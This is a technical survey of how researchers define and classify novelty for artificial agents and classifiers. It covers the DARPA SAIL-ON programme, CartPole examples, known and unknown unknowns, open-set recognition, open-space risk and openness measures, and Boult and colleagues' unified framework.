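# Formal theories and hierarchies of novelty for artificial agents

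## What it means to define novelty for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a program or machine that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. Novelty is roughly anything the agent meets that its design or training did not prepare it for, such as a new kind of object, a rival that behaves differently, or a changed physical constant. Researchers in computer vision, planning and cognitive architecture have tried to define novelty precisely, and some have also sorted novelties into kinds. Their definitions differ, sometimes in details and sometimes on whether novelty is a property of the world or of the agent that meets it.

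Much of this work grew out of SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its manager, Ted Senator, explained the problem through chess in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). He asked whether a chess program could identify and adapt to a rule change in mid-game, such as rooks moving like bishops or a player winning by capturing all the opponent's pawns.

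### One change to a simple task

CartPole is a much smaller game than chess, but it is enough to show where definitions of novelty differ. A simulated cart runs along a frictionless track, carrying an upright pole on an unpowered hinge. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, trying to keep the pole from falling. The problem goes back to the control researchers Barto, Sutton and Anderson. In the current software version, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the agent earns a point for every step. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps (ten seconds of simulated time) have passed.

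In the cart-pole task, the agent sees only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, all of which start at random values close to zero. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) lists the constants hidden from the agent, with their usual values. They include gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the length of the pole (1.0), the force of a push (10) and a steady sideways force on the cart, normally zero. Because the whole world can be described in a few lines, it is a convenient test case, and several proposals about novelty use it.

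Suppose gravity increases somewhat between one attempt and the next, and the agent gets no warning. The world has changed, but it is less clear whether the agent's observations have. None of the four numbers it observes is gravity, and any single set of readings could have come from the old world. The difference appears only across successive readings, because the pole now moves slightly differently after the same readings and the same push. Whether the agent notices depends on its design. An agent that only turns the four readings into a push, with nothing to compare them against, cannot detect the change.

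Boult and colleagues tested an agent that simulates both possible pushes one step ahead, picks the better one, and never updates the constants in its simulation. They were surprised to find that reasonable changes to gravity or to the force of the push did not lower its score. Presumably, a wrong value for gravity seldom changes which push is better. A steady sideways force did lower the score, because it changes which push the agent should make.

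A change in the world can ruin an agent's performance without the agent detecting it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which an AI agent must fly a fighter jet past two missile launchers and destroy an ammunition store. When the experimenters lengthen the missiles' range, the agent loses the jet, registers nothing unusual, and goes on sending aircraft to be shot down. Boult and colleagues raise the reverse case, in which the world stays the same but a random sensor error produces an input that leads the agent to an unexpected state.

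Some researchers restrict the problem to certain kinds of change. Langley (2020), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, asked for agents that respond to sudden, long-term changes in their environments. The problem statement in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) adds that the changes come unannounced and degrade performance. By this statement, a rise in gravity that does not degrade the CartPole agent's performance poses no learning problem, even though the environment is different.

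### Agent, task and world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives notation for the components from which formal treatments usually start. At time *t* the environment *e* is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which may show only part of that state, and takes an action *a*ₜ. The probability of the next state, *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*), depends on the current state, the action and the environment. The agent chooses actions by a policy π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*), which gives the probability of each possible action based on the task *g* and the history *h*ₜ of observations and actions. A reward, *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), measures progress on the task.

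In CartPole, the four moving quantities make up the state, and one can put gravity and the other constants into *e*. Zhu points out that having *e* in the formula does not mean that the agent knows which environment it is in; the agent has to infer this from its history. Zhu also assumes that the environment stays fixed within an episode, an assumption that Senator's mid-game changes would break. Boult and colleagues instead count the constants as part of the world state, so stronger gravity gives a new world state rather than a new environment, as it would in Zhu's notation.

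A task consists of what the agent must achieve and the standard for judging success. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that work on a computer by typing commands. It defines a task as a triple (*I*, *E*, *G*) of the instruction, the software environment, and a grader that checks the result. This lets the experimenters change *E* alone. An agent may, for instance, assume it can write to a certain directory and save its output there. The experimenters make that directory read-only and leave the instruction and grader unchanged. Chadwick and colleagues insist on the same separation because, in their view, changing the goal of the agent under test would defeat the purpose of the experiment. By that rule, Senator's rooks are a fair test, but his game of capturing pawns is not, because it gives the program itself a new goal.

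An agent's world model is what it knows or assumes about its surroundings. Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives a narrower core definition, a model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. For questions of novelty, it makes sense to include models that engineers write by hand, as Chadwick and colleagues do. The CartPole agent that looks one step ahead has a handwritten model with an explicit value for gravity. A neural network trained on the same game may contain no such value and still depend on gravity being about 9.8.

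Chadwick and colleagues tie novelty directly to the world model. They write that "something is not novel in and of itself", only by comparison with experience, ground truth or memory. Suppose an agent's model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km, and a missile flies 51 km. They say this is technically a novelty for an agent that cannot allow for small variations, though probably an inconsequential one.

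### Closed and open worlds

A closed world has a fixed stock of possible objects, rules and events, whereas unforeseen ones can appear in an open world. *NovelGym* (2024), a software testbed for agents that must cope with novelty, describes a closed world as one where the agent knows in advance all the concepts that matter to its task. Machine learning has a statistical version, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes as the assumption that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. A world can be closed in the first sense but not the second. If a driving system that knows every kind of vehicle on the road moves to a city with ten times as many bicycles, it meets no new concepts, but its data no longer match the training distribution.

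Few experimental worlds are open in every respect. Yang and colleagues give the example of a detector that must flag any picture that is not of a hot dog. Its designers cannot list everything that might appear, but they usually assume that every picture will be a realistic photograph, not a sketch. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, distinguishes partially open from fully open worlds on this basis and argues that only fully open worlds test intelligence, because partially open ones shift attention towards skill at a particular problem. Xu grants that closed and partially open worlds are still useful to researchers who examine their assumptions.

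The phrase "open-world evaluation" can also mean something that has little to do with novelty. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), it means testing AI systems on open-ended, real-world tasks, often with internet access, whether or not anything in the world has changed since training.

### Detection, characterisation and accommodation

Researchers commonly divide an agent's response to novelty into detection (noticing the novelty), characterisation (working out what it is) and accommodation (adjusting behaviour to it). In Senator's version, given in DARPA's announcement, the system recognises that the world has changed, characterises how, adapts its response, and updates its model of the world. Many authors treat this last step as part of accommodation.

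Characterisation requires the most prior knowledge. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines it as a description of the novelty in terms of what the agent already knows, for example by its similarity to familiar objects. A hotel robot that meets a stranger might ask for his name. If it cannot characterise him, it can default to reporting to the staff or doing nothing. An agent with only a coarse description is therefore limited to a coarse response. Doing nothing is sometimes correct, and it seems to be the best accommodation available to the CartPole agent under slightly stronger gravity.

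The three parts can fail separately. Singh and colleagues tested seven language models on pairs of tasks, each an original and a version with one assumption changed. On 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, the average success rate fell from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers kept only changes that defeated a reference solution. The differences between models are more informative. Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar success rates on the original tasks, at 73.8 and 75.9 per cent, but fell to 61.4 and 46.6 per cent on the altered ones. Competence at a task is therefore a poor guide to how well a model performs when the task's surroundings change.

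Singh and colleagues also tried a version in which the instruction stated the change but gave no advice on how to handle it. This recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding out what had changed. The models' step-by-step records support this. The models often encountered evidence of the change, such as an error message, but fell short at characterisation because they did not diagnose its cause.

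### Novelty and its near-synonyms

The concepts of anomaly, outlier, out-of-distribution input and distribution shift are closely related to novelty. In *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) distinguish most of them using the example of a system that has learned what horses look like.

If horses are the normal class, a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A novelty can still be normal, such as a horse of a breed that never appeared in the training data.

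An outlier is an improbable member of the distribution of normal data, such as a Falabella, a very small breed of horse, whereas a novelty has no counterpart in earlier experience. *NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset for novelty detection, therefore states that "novelties are not simply outliers".

An out-of-distribution input, such as a flower shown to an animal classifier, belongs to none of the classes in the training data. The term usually applies to one input at a time, so it can fail to cover a novelty such as stronger gravity in CartPole, where each reading may look ordinary on its own.

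A distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the data. Yang and colleagues divide it into covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, and semantic shift, where new classes appear. A shift can simply change the proportions of familiar things, and Boult and colleagues would count that as a novelty only if the description of the world includes those proportions.

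Not everyone keeps to these distinctions, and Hojjati and colleagues note that some studies use the terms interchangeably. Yang and colleagues treat novelty detection as formally the same problem as detecting semantic anomalies. They see the difference mainly as one of motive, since people look for anomalies to catch errors or fraud and for novelties to learn from them. They allow any number of known classes, whereas *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) limits novelty detection to cases with exactly one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes the tasks by context, using "novelty detection" for finding surprises in familiar surroundings and "out-of-distribution detection" for finding data from entirely unfamiliar surroundings.

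Most of these terms come from work on classifiers, which receive an input and return a label. A classifier can decline to answer when an input looks strange, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a game-playing system should also refuse to decide in an environment unlike the one it trained in. The CartPole agent cannot refuse, because it must push left or right fifty times a second. Each push also affects what it observes next.

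### Why the definition matters

Two laboratories could each report an agent robust to novelty in CartPole when one had raised gravity and the other had added a sideways force. The results of Boult and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns nothing could pass the gravity test and fail the other. The same term would then describe different achievements, and a third laboratory trying to repeat the work would not know what to change. Boult and colleagues, who come from several research groups and domains, say they have had such trouble themselves because of ill-specified problems and inconsistent terms.

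Detection is even harder to score without a definition. If an agent raises an alarm when gravity changes but its performance does not suffer, a tester has to know beforehand whether to record a success or a false alarm. Chadwick and colleagues include accurate detection among their measures for the fighter-jet mission, but their plans for generating novelties could lead to wrong scores. They propose to draw the missile range for "easy" novelties from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km. If the agent already assumes a limit of 50 km, as in their own illustration, half of those missiles would have ranges within that limit, and the agent would lose marks for correctly raising no alarm about them.

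According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), some SAIL-ON teams supplied the generators of novelty and others built the agents that had to cope with it, so a shared definition of novelty became more pressing. The agents also differed in kind, so *NovelGym* calls for measures that apply to any agent architecture. It also calls for comparing agents with others of similar ability that do not try to handle novelty, because otherwise a strong agent may look adaptable merely by being strong.

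Working definitions of novelty differed even within this research community. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, presents two. SAIL-ON defines a novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the external world, while Langley describes novelties as transformations of the environment. Stronger gravity in CartPole is a novelty under Langley's description whichever agent is playing. To apply SAIL-ON's definition, a tester must first find out what the agent assumed about gravity, which may be hard when the agent is a trained neural network.

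## Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and open-set recognition

An image classifier's assumptions are easier to identify than a CartPole controller's. A classifier's designers choose a list of classes and train it on examples of each, so a tester can treat anything outside the list as new. Open-set recognition builds on this idea by requiring a classifier to label inputs from its training classes and reject the rest. Researchers in the field also use the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", but they disagree on what these mean.

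### Four kinds of class

The vocabulary goes back to Donald Rumsfeld, who as US Secretary of Defense distinguished things we know we know, things we know we don't know, and things we don't know we don't know. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) expanded his remark into four kinds of class, based on what the system receives in training. The table applies these definitions to a program that reads handwritten digits.

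| Kind of class | What training includes, according to Geng and colleagues | Example for the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples of a class that the system must recognise | The digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 |
| Known unknown | Labelled examples that serve only as negatives | The letters Z, I, J, Q and U |
| Unknown known | No examples, but a description or other side-information | A 7, described as a flat stroke joined to a slanting one |
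| Unknown unknown | No examples and no description | An 8 |

Unknown knowns matter mostly in zero-shot learning, where a system must recognise a class from its description alone. In open-set recognition as Geng and colleagues define it, the system is trained on known knowns only and tested on both known knowns and unknown unknowns.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, leave out unknown knowns and define the other three kinds as sets. The infinite set *Y* contains all possible classes, *C* contains the classes of interest, and *U* = *Y* \ *C* contains all the others. Designers can train the system on a small part of *U*, the background set *B*, whose members are the known unknowns. The unknown unknowns are the rest of *U*, *A* = *U* \ *B*. Because *U* is infinite and *B* is finite, *A* is infinite however many negative examples the designers collect.

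Other authors define the terms by the model's confidence. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of systems that keep learning after initial training, describes known unknowns as inputs that a model cannot predict confidently, and unknown unknowns as inputs from unexplored classes or distributions, for which its predictions are generally overconfident and false. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* counts any confident mistake as an unknown unknown, even if the input comes from a class the model has already learned.

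These definitions can classify the same input differently. Suppose the digit reader meets an 8 and gives low scores to all five of its digits. The 8 is an unknown unknown if we go by the training data, which contained no 8s, but a known unknown if we go by the model's confidence, which is low. If the reader confidently takes a sloppy 4 for a 9, Google Research's definition makes the 4 an unknown unknown, even though the reader trained on thousands of 4s. The definition by training data suits a theory of novelty better because a tester can apply it before running the model, whereas the definition by confidence requires knowing how the model did on the input.

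Authors disagree most about unknown knowns. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines them as training samples that we do not know are known, but its example is test samples of known classes, which do not fit that definition. *A Wholistic View* treats the category as optional and forms it by splitting the knowns in two.

### Uncertainty with and without a model

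In his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) applies the terms more broadly, to any aspect of the world. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects that a system can reason about explicitly, while unknown unknowns are aspects that its models do not capture. For example, if a CartPole agent's model gives gravity as a value between 8 and 12, a rise to 11 is a known unknown. A steady sideways force is an unknown unknown if the model has no term for it.

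Dietterich lists four approaches to known unknowns, and each needs someone to specify in advance what may vary. In robust optimisation, the system picks the plan that does best when an imaginary adversary chooses the worst values within a fixed limit. Regularisation penalises complex models, which for one type of classifier is equivalent to guarding against an adversary who shifts the training examples. A risk-sensitive planner tries to improve its worst outcomes instead of its average. In Dietterich's illustration, the mean of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes rises from 3.06 to 3.94, with a considerable loss of good outcomes. Robust inference places probabilities on the model's parameters or works with a set of probability distributions.

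Risk-sensitive planning shows why such methods protect only against events the model includes. Dietterich reports a proof that maximising the mean of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes is the same as planning against an adversary who can multiply the model's transition probabilities, provided that the product of the multipliers along any path is below 10. If an accident has a probability of 0.02 in the model, the adversary can raise it fivefold to 0.1, and the planner will prepare for that. If the accident has a probability of zero or is missing from the model, no multiplier can make it possible, so making the planner more cautious does not protect against it.

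Dietterich argues that designers cannot build a complete model, because nobody can list every precondition or every consequence of an action. The preconditions for starting a car, for example, include fuel, a charged battery and even the absence of a potato in the tail pipe. Even if a complete model were possible, it would be extremely complex, and a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same accuracy. He concludes that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete model.

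A designer could reserve some probability for "something else". In *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) add a symbol for unknown observations to a list of known ones and define novelty relative to a set of hypotheses. An agent can use the reserved probability to judge how far to distrust its model, but it gets much less help in choosing an action, because nobody has specified what effect any action would have on "something else".

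None of Dietterich's four ideas for handling unknown unknowns requires a full description of the uncertainty. Before acting, a system can try to detect that its model is failing. It can use causal models, which carry over to new situations better than statistical associations do. It can keep a portfolio of different methods in case one fails. Designers can also expand the model, although each addition may introduce errors.

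His evidence for portfolios comes from SATzilla, a program that selects among several solvers for logical puzzles. It solved 92 per cent of 1,490 problems within 1,200 seconds each, while the best single solver managed 80 per cent. The result may not transfer well to classifiers, because a group of classifiers, unlike a puzzle solver, cannot check that its answer is correct.

Dietterich's own work shows how hard it is to detect a failing model. His team trained a vision system to sort insects from freshwater streams into 54 groups. Training divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so the system had to assign any leaf, twig or unfamiliar bug to one of those groups. The team then tried rejecting images on which the system had low confidence. At the confidence threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 per cent of the familiar insects and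 accepted more than 20 per cent of the novel objects.

In another test, the group trained a separate anomaly detector on the letters A and B and had it screen out the letters C to Z. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Detection is easier if the system can wait, because it can compare its latest *k* inputs with the *k* before them and look for a change in distribution, though it will notice the change about *k* steps late.

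### Searching for confident errors

Ordinary checking tends to miss confident errors because it concentrates on low-confidence predictions. In Google Research's example, a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat if the model's confidence in its answer is low, but nobody checks if the confidence is high.

Random checks are not much better when the important cases are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that finds web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind of page, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged.

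Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find the errors. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong. They saw its classification immediately, and trained judges later determined the true label. In an early version, every error earned the same bonus, and the workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find. The researchers then split the job by type of error and made the bonus depend on the classifier's confidence. A worker could earn 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and much less for a low-confidence error.

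For comparison, the researchers had people check equal numbers of items from each band of the classifier's confidence scores, a standard way to find more errors than random sampling. They ran both methods on a hate-speech classifier and an adult-content classifier.

| Classifier | Errors among cases in the sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
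| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier was completely confident that an objectionable page was harmless. The percentages compare two ways of searching and do not show how often the classifiers fail in normal use. The workers could try out a page and submit it only if the classifier got it wrong, whereas the sample included pages regardless of how the classifier judged them.

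The confident errors that the workers found formed patterns, which is the more interesting result for a theory of novelty. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on these errors alone, and it learned to separate them with fairly high accuracy, so the original classifier was missing whole areas of content. The new model did poorly on the errors from the sample, which means that the two searches had found different kinds of mistake. The researchers mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples of rare hate speech that a designer could overlook.

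Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use an algorithm to search for these errors by choosing which cases to have checked. They attribute confident errors to gaps in the model, which typically come from a mismatch between the training data and the cases that arise later. The model cannot detect these errors itself, so the algorithm has to consult an oracle, a source of correct answers such as a human expert. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. It learns simple rules that approximate when the model is confident, then challenges crowd workers to contradict them. All three methods need an outside source to judge the model's predictions, because if an unknown unknown is a confident error, the model's own confidence scores cannot identify it.

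### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the open-set problem, in geometric terms. A vision system turns each image into a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space. The training images occupy small parts of this space, and the rest, far from any training image, is called open space.

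Conventional classifiers label points in open space just as they label points near the training data. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, separates two classes with a flat boundary and assigns everything on each side to the class on that side. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a boundary with dogs on one side and birds and frogs on the other. The classifier labels a raccoon on the dogs' side as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data.

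They considered treating all labels as equally likely throughout open space, since there is no reason to prefer one. But a constant probability spread over an infinite space cannot add up to one. They turned to a ratio of volumes instead:

*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ₒ *f*(*x*) d*x* ÷ ∫ₛ *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. The integral in the denominator covers a large ball *S* that contains all the positive training examples, and the one in the numerator covers the open space *O* inside it. Open-space risk is therefore the share of the region the classifier assigns to the class that lies far from the training data.

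The ratio is easy to calculate in one dimension. Suppose the system describes each animal by a single number, the dogs in the training data score between 4 and 6, and anything more than one unit outside that range is open space. The ball runs from −100 to 100. A classifier that calls everything above 3 a dog labels 97 units as dogs, of which the 93 above 7 are open space, so its risk is 93/97, or about 96 per cent. If it calls only scores between 3 and 8 dogs, it labels 5 units, of which 1 is open space, and its risk falls to 20 per cent.

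In more dimensions, Scheirer and colleagues draw a ball of radius *r* around the training data and a much larger ball of radius *R* around that. A classifier that labels half of the space as positive covers the same share of each ball, so its risk is 1 − (*r*/*R*)*ᵈ*. In two dimensions, with *R* ten times *r*, the risk is 99 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the outer ball grows.

Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the original, so that only the slab between the two counts as a dog. They argue that the risk of a slab falls to zero as the outer ball grows, because the slab becomes a vanishing fraction of it. However, their definition of risk divides by the region labelled as dog rather than the whole ball. By that definition, the risk of a slab in two or more dimensions also approaches 100 per cent, because the slab extends sideways without limit.

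Later results fit this reading. Geng and colleagues note that the open space of the 1-vs-set machine is still unbounded, and they found that its performance dropped sharply as they added unfamiliar classes. On a dataset of letters, its F-measure, a score that combines missed and mistaken recognitions, fell from 81.5 with no unfamiliar classes to 55.4 and then 42.1 as their share grew. The best method in the comparison fell from 96.9 to 91.5 and then 86.2 on the same tests.

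Minimising open-space risk alone would favour a classifier that recognises almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function *f* that minimises

*R*ₒ(*f*) + *λ* *R*ₑ(*f*),

where *R*ₑ is the error on the training data and the constant *λ* sets its weight. The first term shrinks the region that counts as a dog, and the second stops it from shrinking so far that it excludes the dogs in the training data.

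Open-space risk covers only what lies far from the training data. A wolf may have nearly the same feature values as a dog, and if it falls within the region for dogs, a classifier with very low open-space risk will still call it a dog.

### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is, which depends only on the numbers of classes:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes) )

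The target classes are those the system must identify. Suppose a digit classifier is trained on six digits, must identify those six, and is tested on all ten. The openness of this problem is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13.4 per cent. With 100 classes in the test, it would be 1 − √(12/106), or about 66 per cent. When the training, target and test classes are the same, openness is zero.

The formula gives odd results when the system trains on more classes than it has to identify. In an example from Geng and colleagues, with 10 training classes, 3 target classes and 15 test classes, openness is about minus 5 per cent. With 8 training classes, 6 target classes and 10 test classes, it is exactly zero, the value for a closed problem, although two of the test classes never appeared in training. Geng and colleagues replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes.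 The two cases then give 10.6 and 5.7 per cent, and the original example with six digits stays at 13.4 per cent.

Openness is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. Geng and colleagues tabulate how well several systems separate familiar from unfamiliar images, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. An ordinary neural network scored 97.8 on handwritten digits and 67.7 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, though openness was 13.4 per cent in both tests. On a related photograph test with an openness of 61.5 per cent, the same kind of network scored 80.5, higher than on CIFAR-10. The openness formula depends only on the number of classes, not on how closely the unfamiliar ones resemble the familiar ones, which probably matters more.

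Openness depends on how many unfamiliar classes the test contains, so only the tester can calculate it. Some developers nevertheless set their systems' rejection thresholds according to the test's openness. Geng and colleagues object that a developer would not normally have this information, and in their own comparison they set thresholds from the training classes alone. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on all such experiments, which is that testers have to withhold some classes from training to serve as unknown unknowns, so these classes are new only to the system.

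### Rejecting, labelling and learning

An open-set classifier only has to reject unfamiliar inputs. In open-world recognition, a person or another program then labels the rejected inputs, and the system learns the new classes without retraining from scratch. Dietterich's insect system, for example, could set aside unfamiliar bugs for an expert to identify and then add a 55th group. These steps correspond roughly to detection, characterisation and accommodation, except that the system may not do the characterising itself.

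The digit reader's openness would fall as it learned new digits. If it trained on six of the ten digits, rejected a batch of 7s and 8s and then learned them, it would know eight of the ten, and its openness would drop from 13.4 to 5.7 per cent. In an unrestricted setting, new classes may keep arriving, and Scheirer and colleagues expect openness in most such problems to approach 100 per cent as the number of test classes grows.

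The whole cycle depends on its first step, because if the reader accepts an 8 as a 3, nobody labels it and the system never learns the class. Geng and colleagues found that only a few studies dealt with what to do after a rejection. They also pointed out that researchers had not examined what a rejection means. The input might be a poor example of a familiar class, an outlier or a member of a new class, and the system should learn a new class only in the last case.

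More recent reviews describe the same cycle and a similar lack of theory. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025) divides the cycle into rejecting unknown data, discovering new concepts, learning them, and integrating them with existing knowledge without forgetting the old classes. According to Wang, most methods still rely on confidence thresholds, distance scores and similar rules of thumb, which work well in practice but give no formal guarantee of when a system can safely recognise, reject or adapt. In the talk *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Dietterich listed anomaly detection with deep networks and the detection of near misses among the lessons since his address.

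Wang's candidate for a theory is an objective with three parts. A network converts its input *X* into an internal representation *Z*. Training should reduce the information that *Z* keeps about *X* in general, preserve what it contains about the known classes, and reduce what it contains about the unknown ones:

minimise *I*(*Z*; *X*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *Y*known) + *γ* *I*(*Z*; *Y*unknown)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and *β* and *γ* are weights. The designers need examples of the unknown to calculate the last term during training, but any examples they have are already known unknowns.

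### What a reject option changes

A reject option does not necessarily turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns, because it may not be designed for inputs from unknown classes. Geng and colleagues distinguish open-set recognition from an older kind of classification with a reject option, in which the system declines to choose when its confidence is low but still assumes that every input belongs to a known class. This protects against confusing a 4 with a 9, but the system may still confidently classify an 8 as a 3 if 8 is not a known class.

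Dhamija and colleagues show how an unknown input can get a high score. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw score for each class, *l*, into a share of the total:

*S*(class *c*) = exp(*l* for *c*) ÷ sum of exp(*l*) over all known classes

The shares always add up to one, so the network cannot answer "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between raw scores. An input that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confident result as a clear example of one class, if its score for that class exceeds the others by the same margin.

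One remedy is to add a class for everything else and train it on negative examples. To test this, Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on the ten handwritten digits, used Latin letters as known unknowns, and then tested them on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, as unknown unknowns. A network trained only on the digits gave most of the Devanagari characters a high score for some digit. Adding the class for letters put most of them in the reject region, so training on one kind of unknown helped with another, but many still overlapped the digits, some with high scores.

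Their own method does not require the unknowns to resemble one another. For a digit, the training loss is the usual −log *S*(*c*). For a letter, it is the average of −log *S*(*c*) over all ten digits, which is smallest when the network gives every digit a score of 0.1. A further term pushes the internal signals for letters towards zero and those for digits above a minimum strength. This separated the Devanagari characters from the digits much more clearly, presumably because the network no longer had to learn what letters look like to reject them.

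So a reject option prepares the system for one general possibility, that an input belongs to none of its classes. If the system rejects an 8, it treats that input as unknown, but the class of 8s is as unfamiliar as before and the system cannot tell an 8 from a 7 among its rejects. If it accepts an 8 as a 3, the reject option makes no difference. The label "unknown unknown" therefore fits an input in relation to a particular system better than it fits a class. Attenberg and colleagues write that their workers' discoveries turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns. They use the phrase in a stronger sense, because the company then has actual examples and can prepare for more of them.

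### What the definitions leave out for an agent that acts

An open-set classifier judges one input at a time, which Geng and colleagues list among the limits of nearly all existing methods. Open-space risk could therefore miss a change in gravity in CartPole, which shows only across successive readings. A designer could treat a whole transition as one input: the four readings, the push and the next four readings. Stronger gravity might then put some inputs in open space. But the definition does not specify how to describe the input, and a designer who does not expect the dynamics to change has no obvious reason to choose this description.

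The definitions also depend on the task only through its list of classes. A detector built on them should flag a bird that flies behind the cart, because the bird belongs to no training class, even though it doesn't affect balancing the pole. The sideways force does affect balancing but introduces no new class.

The definitions also don't account for the consequences of mistakes. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their version of open-space risk includes no loss function, so mistaking a raccoon for a dog counts the same regardless of what follows. Dietterich's insect study calculates error rates with rejection as a separate, safe outcome, because a scientist can always look at the specimen later. A CartPole agent has no such safe option, and a method that waits for 50 steps of evidence responds one second late.

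Dietterich planned to extend his work to agents that learn by acting. His project summary, on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, proposes algorithms that act to minimise the risk from unknown unknowns. Under the proposal, systems would consider as many variables as possible so that they could detect unknown side effects of their own actions as well as strange inputs. Boult, a co-author of the paper on open-space risk and the experiments with Devanagari, later extended this tradition beyond classifiers with the unified framework, which includes the state of the world, the agent's observations and the cost of its actions.

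## The unified framework of Boult and colleagues: world, observation and agent novelty

Boult and colleagues released their framework as a preprint in 2020 and published a revised version, *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference version has fourteen authors, from institutions including the University of Colorado, Notre Dame and Washington State. In 2024 Boult and colleagues expanded the framework into a book, produced by SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group, with separate chapters that develop theories for particular domains.

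### One framework, many theories

The framework is a template for building theories of novelty. A researcher describes the possible states of the world, specifies what the agent can observe, supplies functions that score differences and losses, and sets thresholds. Each set of choices gives a different theory, so any one task has infinitely many. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) conclude that nobody can construct a universal theory, because each domain needs its own account of what counts as a difference and what counts as a loss.

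Boult and colleagues call these theories implicit, by analogy with geometry. The equation *x*² + *y*² = 1 lets anyone check whether a point lies on the unit circle without a procedure for drawing the circle. Similarly, the researcher's functions let a tester check whether a state is novel without a procedure for generating novelties. Boult and colleagues believe that any theory built on such a procedure must be incomplete.

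### The world, the observation and the agent's state

At time *t* the world is in a state *w*ₜ, which Boult and colleagues represent as a list of numbers. The list can cover only the region that the agent samples or that matters to the task, or even a finite set of items. For CartPole, they include the hidden constants, the four changing quantities, and the limits at which an attempt ends. Lowering the pole's permitted lean from 12 degrees to 6 would therefore change the world state, although most people would probably say that the task had changed.

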